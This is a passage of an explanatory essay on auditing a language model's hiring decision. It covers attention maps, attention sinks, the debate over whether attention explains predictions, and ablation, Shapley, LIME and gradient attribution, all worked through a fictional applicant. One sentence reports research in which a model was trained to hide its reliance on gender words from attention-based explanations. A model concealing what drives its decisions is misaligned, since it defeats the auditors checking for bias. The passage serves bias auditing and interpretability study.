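Suppose a model has two layers. In layer 1, "club" puts 0.8 of its attention on "women's" and 0.2 on itself, while the answer position puts all of its attention on itself. In layer 2, the answer position puts 0.8 on "club", 0.2 on itself and none on "women's", so a map of layer 2 would leave "women's" white. After the adjustment for old content, the weight from the answer position to "club" in layer 2 is 0.4, and the weight from "club" to "women's" in layer 1 is also 0.4. The rollout for "women's" is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, with 0.24 for "club" and 0.6 for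 the answer position itself.

Attention flow, the second method, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could pass through them. The narrowest pipe limits each path, so in the example "women's" gets 0.4 instead of 0.16. Flow needs far more computation than rollout. Doubling the length of a CV takes rollout about four times as much work and flow about sixteen times as much. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a rival method, considers flow too computationally demanding for large language models.

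Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking from attention. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. This large gain did not carry over to a model that judged whether film reviews were positive. For that model, they compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word. The correlations were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, all too low to be useful.

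Both test models read the whole text at once. In a generative model, each position can draw only on earlier ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias rollout and flow towards the start of the text unless corrected for. *AtMan* adapted rollout to a generative model and found that it did badly. On a set of reading comprehension questions, rollout picked out the relevant text with an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method. That method suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output.

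They also point out that rollout ignores the model's output probabilities. For Anna, rollout from the position before the answer would give the same map whether the employer wanted to explain "reject" or "invite". And because rollout uses only the attention weights, the comma with the tiny value vector would again count for more than "women's". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats "information flow" in a rollout as a property of the calculation, distinct from what happens to the vectors inside the model.

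### Why the first token gets so much attention

On a map from a generative model, the first token often receives more attention than the whole CV. Researchers call this token an attention sink, and it is usually a marker that software adds to show where the text begins. Barbero and colleagues ran 170 prompts through three sizes of Llama 3.1 and counted the heads whose attention to the first token averaged more than 0.8. These made up 46% of heads in the smallest model, 73% in the middle one and 78% in the largest.

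The softmax formula largely explains this. A head's weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to add at some position must still put its weight somewhere. If it puts nearly all of it on a token with a very short value vector, it changes almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. The head gave a high weight to the previous token if it was an apostrophe, and otherwise gave its weight to the start marker. In the example, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also found unusually short keys and values at the first token. The first token still gets high scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

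Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help the model by limiting mixing. If every head at every layer blended the whole text, all positions would come to hold much the same information. To test this, they changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much further when they removed the start marker. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths and found almost no sinks in those that had seen only very short texts. A model trained without a fixed start marker still formed its sink at the first token, whatever it was. If the employer's prompt to such a model began with the word "Rate", a map might show "Rate" as the main influence on Anna's result.

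When there is a sink, the map's appearance also depends on how the software scales the colours, even though the model has done the same thing each time. Suppose the start marker takes a weight of 0.80 and "women's" takes 0.01. If the software scales the colours to the largest weight, "women's" gets an eightieth of the full colour and the CV looks blank. If the software drops the marker and rescales the remaining 0.20 to add up to one, "women's" rises to 0.05 and may become the darkest word on the page.

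Punctuation and small grammatical words can also stand out, and they are harder to interpret. A head may put unneeded weight on a comma, as seems to happen in BERT. But the comma after "women's chess club" can also carry information about those words, since it comes after them, and the answer position can then draw on that information. A dark comma could therefore mean that a head was idle or that it was using information about the chess club. A norm-based map would help distinguish the two, since an idle head should show little contribution there, but it would not show which earlier words the comma's information came from.

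### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known dispute over attention maps concerned an older kind of model. The LSTM, a design common before transformers, reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. In the disputed models, an LSTM or a similar network usually read the text in both directions, attention weighted the results, and a final layer chose a label such as "positive review".

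In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them greatly should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on models that classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

To test agreement, they compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. They measured rank agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. On film reviews, attention and leave-one-out scores agreed at about 0.3. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, agreement was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. Agreement was much higher when the researchers replaced the LSTM with a simple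 layer that processed each word separately. On film reviews, agreement between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the LSTM mixes information from different words before attention is applied, so the weight at a word's position also reflects other words.

The second test kept the trained model but replaced its attention weights in two ways: by shuffling them at random 100 times for each text, and by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output nearly unchanged. In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and an alternative highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The exceptions included hospital summaries that clearly indicated diabetes, where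 different weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words carried the evidence.

The replacement test shows that for many texts the output did not depend on where the attention went, so readers cannot single out a highlighted word as the reason for the prediction. The test is weaker evidence about how the model used its own attention weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the model might never have produced the replacement weights, and that a prediction may have more than one good explanation. They also do not treat gradients and leave-one-out scores as ground truth.

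Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer, leaving aside whether those inputs still corresponded to words. Their models sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic. In one test they set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the decision changed, then did the same with a weight picked at random. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. This was surprising because these models weighted whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text. Repetition may partly explain the result, since a question with several sentences about sport still contains plenty of evidence of its topic after one is removed.

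Serrano and Smith then removed weights one at a time in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradients often took far fewer still. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the number of texts for which gradients took fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number for which attention did. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. The weights therefore contained some information about importance in these models, but a reader who took the top few as the reasons for the decision would often have been wrong.

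Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with other importance measures but objected to the replacement test. They first argued that some of the tasks did not need attention. They forced a model to give every position the same weight and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. On one set of news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If equal weights work this well, shuffled weights should too, so shuffling weights on such a task reveals little about tasks where attention matters.

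They also tested whether the trained weights contained information that the alternative weights lacked. They built a simple model that processed each word separately and used fixed attention weights instead of learning its own. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with weights from the original LSTM model, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words mattered, and the alternatives did not describe the text equally well.

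The alternative weights in that comparison came from a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first with different attention, whereas Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately. The second model's weights did differ from the first's, but by less than the weights Jain and Wallace had found. Two models can therefore make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. They accept that a map may be a plausible explanation, but caution researchers against expecting a single faithful one.

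Anna would need a faithful explanation, and the two sides disagreed less about faithfulness than their titles suggest. None of the three papers tested a generative transformer, so their figures do not apply to the model that read her CV. The mixing problem does apply, probably more strongly, because a transformer mixes information between positions in every layer. Low weights are no safer to interpret than high ones. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a model can give very little attention to words that reveal gender and still rely on them, which matters to anyone who hopes to use attention to detect bias.

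### Attention in generative models

Anna's employer may have included an instruction such as "Do not consider the applicant's sex". High weights on this sentence in an attention map may not mean that the model obeyed it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a language model that was told not to use a particular word, and compared the cases in which it complied with those in which it used the word anyway. Average attention hardly differed between the two at the point where the model chose its output. In the prompts where most failures occurred, the words "Do not" got an average weight of 0.006 whether the model obeyed or not, and the forbidden word got 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. These are averages over heads, so a few heads might still have behaved differently.

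Cohen-Wang and colleagues used attention more productively, to predict how much each part of a prompt influences the model's output. They removed random parts of many prompts and measured how much less likely the original output became. They then assigned each attention head a coefficient, chosen so that the weighted sum of the heads' attention predicted these effects as well as possible. For a new prompt, the method needs only the attention weights and the coefficients. It performed about as well as methods that remove parts of every new prompt, with a fraction of the computation. Attention therefore contains usable information about influence, at least once someone has worked out which heads to rely on. But the evidence for that influence comes from the removals, and an employer would have to repeat them and refit the coefficients for each new model.

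In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention in four small generative models and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too. They focused on articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers believe help a model carry information across a sentence. They added a fixed bonus to these tokens' scores before the softmax step, in every head of every layer. The largest bonus raised the tokens' attention weights by 16% to 24% at a distance of five tokens.

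If attention to these tokens helped the models retain earlier text, the change should have improved their performance. GPT-2 and the 1B version of Llama 3.2 showed no significant benefit. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. The 3B version of Llama 3.2 got worse, but the researchers ran that test only twice and treat the result as preliminary. In a separate experiment, inserting new commas at likely clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words, and in the larger Llama model it improved the ranking of the correct word. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter much more for the information in their vectors than for the amount of attention they get.

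This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers confirmed before looking for an effect that the weights had moved. But they confirmed the shift only at a distance of five tokens, and many of the null results concern distances of 40 or more. The bonus was also uniform, and a few heads could matter a great deal even if raising all of them together has no effect.

Their other argument against attention is less convincing. When tested on recalling a name from 80 tokens earlier in a text, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three decoys in 84% of trials, against 58.5% for the smaller Llama model. The paper presents this as the opposite of what one would expect from the models' attention. But attention fades faster with distance in the Llama model, so its recall should be worse if attention matters.

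### From a map to a test

Attention is the only way information moves between positions in a transformer, so a complete set of attention weights shows the routes by which the words "women's chess club" could have affected Anna's answer. In practice the weights rule out very little, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero and there are thousands of routes through the layers.

Maps are more useful for deciding what to investigate. An auditor who collects them for 500 CVs might notice that a few heads regularly connect the answer position to applicants' first names. This would be a good reason to test whether names affect the result, but not evidence that they do. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also recommends using maps to form hypotheses, then intervening inside the model to test them.

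The auditor could set those heads' weights on the names to zero and run the CVs again. If the probability of "invite" changed, that would be evidence that the connection affected the output. If it stayed the same, the names might still have mattered, because other positions could have picked up the information in earlier layers and passed it on.

Until someone has done such a test, the employer can truthfully tell Anna that certain heads gave high weights to her experience line, but it has no basis for saying that her experience led to the rejection. Replacing the words in the CV is a more direct check, because it covers every route through the model by which those words could affect the decision.

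## Measuring a word's impact by removing or replacing it

To measure the impact of "women's chess club", an auditor can run Anna's CV through the model with and without that line and compare the outputs. Unlike drawing an attention map, this works even if the auditor can only use the model through an interface. The auditor has to decide which output to measure, how to divide up the CV and what to put in place of a deleted part. Competent auditors who choose differently can get different results from the same model.

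### Which output to measure

The probability of "invite" is the obvious choice, since the employer compares it with the threshold. The auditor could also use the margin, the probability of "invite" minus that of "reject". If the model only answers with one of these two words, the margin changes by twice as much as the probability, and the ranking of the words in the CV stays the same. The margin is safer when other answers are possible. Suppose a deletion makes the model more likely to begin with "The applicant", and the probabilities of "invite" and "reject" each fall by 0.10. Judged by the probability of "invite", the model looks less favourable to Anna, but the margin has not changed.

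Many methods use log-odds instead, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability. On this scale, a rise from 0.40 to 0.60 counts as 0.81, and a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 counts as 1.65. Log-odds scores can be added up without ever producing an impossible probability such as 1.1. But they make a word that lifts an applicant from 0.01 to 0.05 look about twice as important as one that gets Anna an interview. For a decision with a threshold, plain probabilities are easier to interpret.

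A score is also hard to interpret without knowing which answer it refers to. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on System One models, a new kind of classifier built from language models. These models return a probability for each option on a fixed list without writing any text, so an employer using one could read off the 0.40 directly. They measured how each deletion changed the probability of the option the model had chosen for the full text. For Anna's CV that option is "reject", at 0.60, so a word that helped her would get a negative score.

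The choice is harder when the model writes an explanation before it decides. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) measures how much the log-probability of the original response drops when part of the prompt is removed. That response includes the explanation as well as the decision, so if the explanation mentions chess, deleting the chess club from the prompt makes that exact response very unlikely, whether or not chess affected the decision.

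*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) generates a new response each time and measures how close its meaning is to the original's. This has the same weakness, because a rejection and an invitation with nearly the same wording could score as more similar than two rejections with different reasoning. If only the decision matters, counting how often the runs end in "invite" is better, but each version of the CV then needs many runs.

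### How to divide the text

Tokens make poor units for an explanation. If a surname consists of three tokens, deleting one leaves a misspelt name. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show the same programming request scored by token and by requirement. The scores are spread across so many tokens that a programmer could hardly tell which requirement mattered. The researchers therefore treat each requirement as one unit. When they added requirements that did not change the model's output, their method correctly gave those requirements scores close to zero.

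A CV divides naturally into phrases or lines. Larger units need fewer runs, but they can hide which words affected the result. If "women's chess club" is one unit, its score cannot show whether the model marked Anna down for "women's" or for "chess". An organisation can also choose units that suit it. An employer that merged the chess club with a line about a prize could truthfully report that Anna's "interests" had no impact, even if the prize raised her score and the club lowered it by the same amount. A sensible auditor starts with lines, then splits any that could contain something sensitive.

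### What to put in place of a removed part

Deleting part of the text is the simplest option, but the gap may itself affect the model's output. For example, deleting "Anna" from a CV removes a sign of the applicant's sex but also makes the CV look incomplete. If the model marks down incomplete CVs, the two effects may cancel out. Each possible replacement tests for something slightly different.

| What replaces "Anna" | What the comparison measures |
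|---|---|
| Nothing | How the model treats the CV when the name is missing |
| A marker such as "[name removed]" | How it treats the CV when someone has visibly anonymised it |
| Another woman's name | Whether this particular name matters |
| A man's name | Whether it matters that the name is a woman's, as far as the two names are alike in other ways |

None of these replacements is correct for every purpose. A result such as "the name had an impact of −0.10" is incomplete unless it includes what the name was compared with.

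### Leave-one-out

Suppose the auditor divides Anna's CV into three parts: her name (N), the chess club (C) and the experience line (E). The auditor deletes parts without replacing them and measures the probability of "invite" for all eight combinations of present and absent parts. The employer's instructions stay the same in every run.

| Parts in the CV | Chance of "invite" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
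| E | 0.60 |
| N | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 |
| N and C | 0.20 |
| E and N | 0.40 |
| E and C | 0.40 |
| E, N and C (Anna's actual CV) | 0.40 |

In these invented figures, the experience line adds 0.20 in every combination. One sign that the applicant is a woman subtracts 0.20, and a second makes no further difference.

Leave-one-out compares the full CV with the same CV minus one part. If v stands for the chance of "invite" with the given parts, the score of part i is

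LOO(i) = v(all parts) − v(all parts except i).

This is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 for both the name and the chess club, because either one alone is enough to signal Anna's sex. For the experience line, it is 0.40 − 0.20 = +0.20.

These scores are correct. If Anna deletes only her name or only the chess club, she still gets 0.40 and no interview. An employer could therefore truthfully report that neither had any impact, and Anna would conclude that her sex played no role. But if the auditor deletes both, her chance rises to 0.60, above the 0.50 threshold.

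Naudot and colleagues give a related example in which two features produce a result only together. Removing either one eliminates the whole result, so leave-one-out credits each with the full effect, and the scores add up to twice the actual effect. Leave-one-out can therefore overstate impact as well as miss it, so its scores can't be relied on as shares of a total.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint project among the participants. Here the participants are the parts of the CV. The auditor starts with an empty CV, adds the parts one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. Since a part's effect depends on which parts are already there, the auditor repeats this for every possible order and averages each part's changes.

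| Order of adding | N | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, C, E | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| N, E, C | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| E, N, C | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| C, N, E | 0 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| C, E, N | 0 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| E, C, N | 0 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.10** | **−0.10** | **+0.20** |

Whichever of N and C comes first takes the whole penalty. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets −0.10.

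The same calculation can go through sets of parts instead of orders. For n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The exclamation mark means multiplying all whole numbers up to that number, so 3! is 6. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. For the name, the sum is

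⅓ × (0.20 − 0.40) + ⅙ × (0.20 − 0.20) + ⅙ × (0.40 − 0.60) + ⅓ × (0.40 − 0.40) = −0.10.

Shapley values add up to the difference between the scores of the full CV and the CV with no parts. Two parts with identical effects get the same value, and a part that never changes the score gets zero. Leave-one-out has only some of these properties. In Anna's case the values add up to zero, because the full CV and the CV with no parts both score 0.40. Her experience raised her chance by 0.20, and the signs of her sex lowered it by the same amount.

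The total depends on the starting point. Naudot and colleagues use the model's output for an empty prompt. If Anna's employer started from a typical applicant's CV instead, every score could change, even though the model and Anna's CV stayed the same.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the model with a simple formula that adds up one number per part. The auditor deletes random sets of parts, records the outputs and chooses the numbers that best predict them. In symbols, LIME minimises

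Σ π(z) × [ v(z) − β₀ − β₁z₁ − … − βₙzₙ ]² + Ω(β).

Each z is one version of the CV, with zᵢ equal to 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing. The scores are β₁ to βₙ, and β₀ is a constant. The weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original, so they count more. The last term, Ω, is a penalty that keeps the scores small or few.

How quickly π falls is a setting, and it can determine the result. For Anna's eight CVs, without the penalty term, the name and the chess club each get −0.10 if all eight count equally, −0.07 if the weight halves with every missing part, and −0.02 if it falls to a tenth with every missing part. A reader would probably dismiss both at −0.02. The experience line gets +0.20 in all three cases. As π falls faster, LIME's results approach those of leave-one-out, and nothing in Anna's CV determines how fast it should fall.

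There is one set of weights that turns this kind of fit into Shapley values. Kernel SHAP uses

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ B × k × (n − k) ],

where k is the number of parts present and B is the number of different ways to choose k parts out of n. It also forces the formula to match the model exactly for the full and the empty text. As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains, these weights favour versions with very few or very many parts, where the effect of a single part is easiest to see. With ten parts, a version that keeps one counts 70 times as much as a version that keeps five. If the auditor includes every possible version, the result is exactly the Shapley value.

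### Which question each score answers

Leave-one-out measures how a single edit to the real CV changes its score. Shapley values divide up the difference in score between two CVs, and they do not predict the effect of any particular edit. If Anna read her name's −0.10 as a prediction, she would expect a nameless CV to score 0.50, just enough for an interview, but it would score 0.40. In the table of eight CVs, adding or removing the name changes the score by 0.20 or not at all.

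For someone looking for discrimination, the Shapley values are more useful here because they are not zero. But each value gets smaller as more parts of a CV signal the person's sex. If Anna's CV also gave her title as "Ms" and named a women's college, four parts would signal her sex and each would get −0.05, though their combined effect would still be −0.20. A reader who looked only at the largest scores would see her experience line and miss the effect of her sex.

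In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose scoring each part of a prompt only by the information that the rest of the prompt does not supply, so that repeated information gets no credit. They argue that crediting every repetition can give the false impression that many independent sources supported an answer. In their example, two people give a stranger the same directions to a café and a third gives different ones. The researchers would credit the first person and give the second almost nothing. However, their formula gives zero to both of two exact duplicates, because each adds nothing once the other is there.

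That may be acceptable for a system that retrieves five copies of the same news story, but it would be harmful in a discrimination investigation. Anna's name and her chess club would presumably both score about zero, as with leave-one-out, so the explanation would be cleaner but would omit the reason she didn't get an interview.

The most informative test in Anna's case is to delete the name and the chess club together, which takes one extra run and directly shows whether these signs of her sex lowered her score. But the auditor has to know beforehand which words to group, and may overlook a proxy such as a career break.

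### Interactions between words

An interaction means that the effect of one part depends on whether another is present. For two parts it can be computed as

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).

For the name and the chess club, the interaction is 0.20 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.40 = +0.20, and it is the same with the experience line present throughout. The positive sign means that the model applies a combined penalty of −0.20 instead of the −0.40 that two separate penalties would add up to. It does not mean that the combination helps Anna.

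A single score per word cannot show this pattern, because two words that each lower the score by 0.10 independently would also have Shapley values of −0.10. In that case, deleting the chess club alone would raise Anna's score to 0.50 and get her an interview. Her lawyer would then have a different case, and a career adviser would give her different advice.

The auditor can find interactions by deleting lines in pairs. A CV with 20 lines has 190 pairs, so this takes 211 runs, including 20 single deletions and one run on the full CV. But if three lines each signal Anna's sex, deleting any two leaves the third, so no pair appears to matter. Larger groups quickly become too numerous to test. Approximations exist, including one in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), but someone still has to interpret the longer list of scores they produce.

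Whether the parts of a CV interact also depends on the chosen output. In probabilities, the experience line adds 0.20 to every version of Anna's CV, so it does not interact with the other parts. In log-odds, it adds 0.81 to the empty CV and 0.98 to a CV with only her name. An auditor who switches to log-odds would therefore find, from the same eight measurements, that experience matters more for women. If the output is whether the applicant gets an interview, leave-one-out gives all three parts an impact of zero, because no single deletion raises Anna's probability past 0.50.

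### Text unlike anything in the training data

A language model learns from text that people wrote to make sense, so deleting words can produce input of a kind it rarely or never encountered, such as a job title followed by no employer and half a date. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the change in output then partly reflects the model's response to strange input, not just the missing word's role. This is likely to affect Shapley values and LIME more than leave-one-out, because leave-one-out removes only one part of the CV, while most of the possible versions of a 20-line CV lack about half the lines.

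Researchers disagree about whether replacing a word with a special marker solves the problem. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token, so that "He is a green hand" becomes "He is a [MASK] hand", and treats this as a way to remove the word's meaning without creating unfamiliar input. Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary generative models never learned to read any such marker as missing information. They have the better argument, because the marker is neutral only for a model that learned from text with such gaps, as BERT did, and Anna's employer is unlikely to be using such a model.

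Madsen and colleagues therefore trained their own model, Steerling-8B, for the company Guide Labs. It learned to fill in randomly masked tokens during training, so masked text is normal input for it. It scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This trade-off might be acceptable for a new recruitment tool, but the approach does not help explain a decision by a model that someone else has already trained in the usual way.

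Another remedy is to fill the gap with a word that fits. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes ReAGent, which uses a smaller language model to suggest replacements. The edited text stays readable, but the second model adds computation and may bring in its own biases. If it mostly suggests men's names for engineers, for example, the auditor unintentionally tests the effect of changing the person's sex.

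Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement at all. They replace a token with every token in the model's vocabulary in turn and average the results, giving more weight to tokens that the model itself considers likely in that place. The score of a token is

A = log [ P(response, given the prompt) / Σₜ P(response, given the prompt with t instead) × P(t, given the rest of the prompt) ].

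The sum covers every token t in the vocabulary. A positive score means the actual token made the response more likely than a typical substitute would have, and a negative score means the opposite. In one case, the second half of "Passage" at the start of a question got a negative score because the ending of "Sentence" would have suited a small Llama model better. When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model's garbled answer became coherent. This result is encouraging because the score led to a testable prediction.

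The method needs the probability of every token, which providers' interfaces rarely return. It also takes a lot of computing time, because the calculation goes through the whole vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens or more, for each position in the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues suggest restricting it to the most likely tokens. They compared their scores with those from LIME, gradient methods and others on six models of under two billion parameters, and theirs usually did better or about as well. However, they used only seven short prompts, so the evidence is thin.

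It would probably also miss the bias in Anna's CV. The weights depend on the rest of the text, which mentions a women's chess club, so the most likely substitutes for "Anna" would be other women's names. The model would treat those names the same way, so hers would score close to zero. Realistic replacements avoid strange text, but the more closely they fit the context, the more they preserve what the rest of the text reveals about the person.

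### Gradients and integrated gradients

An auditor who has the model's weights can use gradients to roughly estimate each word's impact with far less computation. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, and computing them for all words at once takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

Anna wants to know what would happen without the word, which is a much larger change than the gradient measures. Madsen and colleagues point out that the gradient is a good substitute only if the output changes at a steady rate all the way, and that ordinary training does nothing to ensure this. The gradient is likely to fail when words are redundant. If the chess club already shows that the applicant is a woman, slightly changing the numbers for "Anna" may barely affect the output.

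Integrated gradients address this by moving the text gradually from a baseline to its actual form and averaging the gradients on the way. With S steps, the score of word i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/S) Σₛ ∇ᵢ f(b + (s/S)(x − b)).

Here x stands for the numbers that represent the actual words, b for those that represent the baseline, and f for the output. The symbol ∇ᵢ is the gradient for word i, and the dot has the same meaning as in the attention formula. With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the text's output and the baseline's. Fifty steps take fifty forward and fifty backward passes through the model. The auditor again has to choose a baseline, and the points between it and the text are blends of numbers that don't correspond to real words.

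Huang and Chan's method for generative models multiplies each token's attention weight and value vector by the gradient of the next token's score. Unlike a plain attention map, the gradient shows whether a token raised or lowered that score. But the method then sets negative results to zero, so an explanation of "invite" would leave "women's" blank because the word lowered Anna's chances. The auditor would have to explain "reject" as well to see the word's effect.

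### Getting by with fewer runs

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of parts, or 2ⁿ versions of the text for n parts. Anna's three parts need 8 versions, ten lines need 1,024 and twenty lines need 1,048,576. Leave-one-out needs only n + 1. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which recommends Shapley values for explaining how language models read financial text, calls this exponential growth a notable limitation. In practice, software estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations, which adds sampling error to any randomness in the model's answers.

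Shapley estimates can lose their theoretical advantages when they use few samples. Cheng and colleagues compared the methods on 3,279 questions about documents in which people had marked the relevant passages. The documents had about 37 units on average, which allows more than 100 billion combinations, and Kernel SHAP tested 32 of them. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, people had marked Kernel SHAP's top-ranked unit as relevant for 54% of the questions. The figure was 63% for leave-one-out, 66% for LIME with 32 versions, and 79% for ContextCite, a relative of LIME that used 128 versions. These figures measure agreement with people, not faithfulness, but they suggest that an employer should not assume that Shapley estimates from so few samples are better than leave-one-out.

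Naudot and colleagues propose a sliding window as a compromise. It computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts at a time, keeps everything outside the window in place and then moves by one part. For twenty lines and a window of four, it needs at most 272 versions of the text. But it can miss redundancy between distant parts. Suppose Anna's CV has her name at the top, then her experience, then the chess club, and the window covers two parts. The name and the club are never in the window together, so one is always present while the auditor tests the other, and both get zero. If they were neighbours at the top of the page, the name would get −0.10 and the club −0.05, although the model treats them identically.

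Leave-one-out takes a lot of computation when it deletes one token at a time from a long text. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) mention several existing shortcuts in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. Software can reuse the calculations for everything before the deleted word, use a smaller model instead, or delete whole sections first and then test individual words only in the sections whose deletion changes the result. The last shortcut would fail on Anna's CV, because deleting the header or the interests section alone would change nothing. Using a smaller model is also risky, because it may not share the larger one's biases.

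Liaw and colleagues' own method reduces the model's attention to tokens by degrees instead of deleting them. It combines gradients with random mixtures of tokens to estimate all the leave-one-out scores together. Liaw and colleagues prove that the number of calls to the model depends on the required accuracy, not the length of the text, if the joint effects of many tokens fade quickly enough. They also prove that no method with the same access can do substantially better. So far they have tested it on a small Llama model and a small task. It requires access to the model's internals, and each call takes more computation than an ordinary run. Even perfect estimates would be zero for Anna's name and chess club, because their true leave-one-out scores are zero.

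Jevidence, a method from Cheng and colleagues, requires no deletions once it is trained. They computed leave-one-out scores for 44,747 training questions and fitted a formula that predicts the scores from the model's attention, much as Cohen-Wang and colleagues had done with random deletions. For a new question, the formula adds 2% to 7% to the model's decision time, while leave-one-out takes more than 30 times as long. The formula's scores also matched the human markings more often than the leave-one-out scores used to fit it. The gap was 1 to 5 percentage points where deleting a single marked passage noticeably changed the model's probability, and 20 to 42 points elsewhere.

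Some of those other questions contained redundant evidence, which leave-one-out misses. The model could answer others without the document, so a score of zero accurately describes what it did. Cheng and colleagues say they want to find the passages relevant to the question, whether or not those passages influenced the model, and they count it as a strength that Jevidence often finds the right evidence even when the model's answer is wrong. An employer that used such a tool to explain rejections could highlight Anna's experience line because a hiring decision should depend on experience.

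## Separating a word's impact from the model's randomness

The table of Anna's eight CVs listed an exact chance of "invite" for each version. An auditor who sees only a model's answers has to estimate each chance by running the same version many times. With too few runs, randomness in the answers can hide a word's impact or create the appearance of one that doesn't exist.

The quickest test, running the CV once with certain words and once without them, can't reliably separate the words' effect from the model's randomness. Suppose deleting only "women's chess club" leaves Anna's chance at 0.40. The two answers still differ by luck in 48% of such comparisons (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4). If the auditor also deletes her name and her chance rises to 0.60, the two answers differ in 52% of comparisons. A changed answer is therefore almost as likely when the deletion has no effect as when it lifts Anna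 past the threshold.

Researchers also rely on single answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that, across 12,000 suggestions for using plastic bottles, a model's own randomness accounted for 10.56% to 33.70% of the variance in the results. It warns that many published comparisons of prompts or models may reflect noise. Those percentages come from a creative task and could be quite different for hiring decisions.

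### Sampling versions and sampling answers

An auditor who estimates Shapley values faces two sources of sampling error. A long CV has too many combinations of parts to test them all, so the auditor tests a random selection of versions. The model's answers also vary at random, so each version's result is only an estimate. Testing more versions still leaves each result inexact, and the auditor can't learn about untested combinations by collecting more answers to the same versions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly separates variation due to items, prompt wording and repetition. All three shrink as researchers average over more samples, but variation due to the choice of temperature, model or scoring method shrinks only if they also average over several such choices.

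Anna's results vary more within each version than between versions. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The chance of "invite" has a variance of 0.0175 across her eight versions. Single yes-or-no answers within one version have an average variance of 0.21, twelve times as large.

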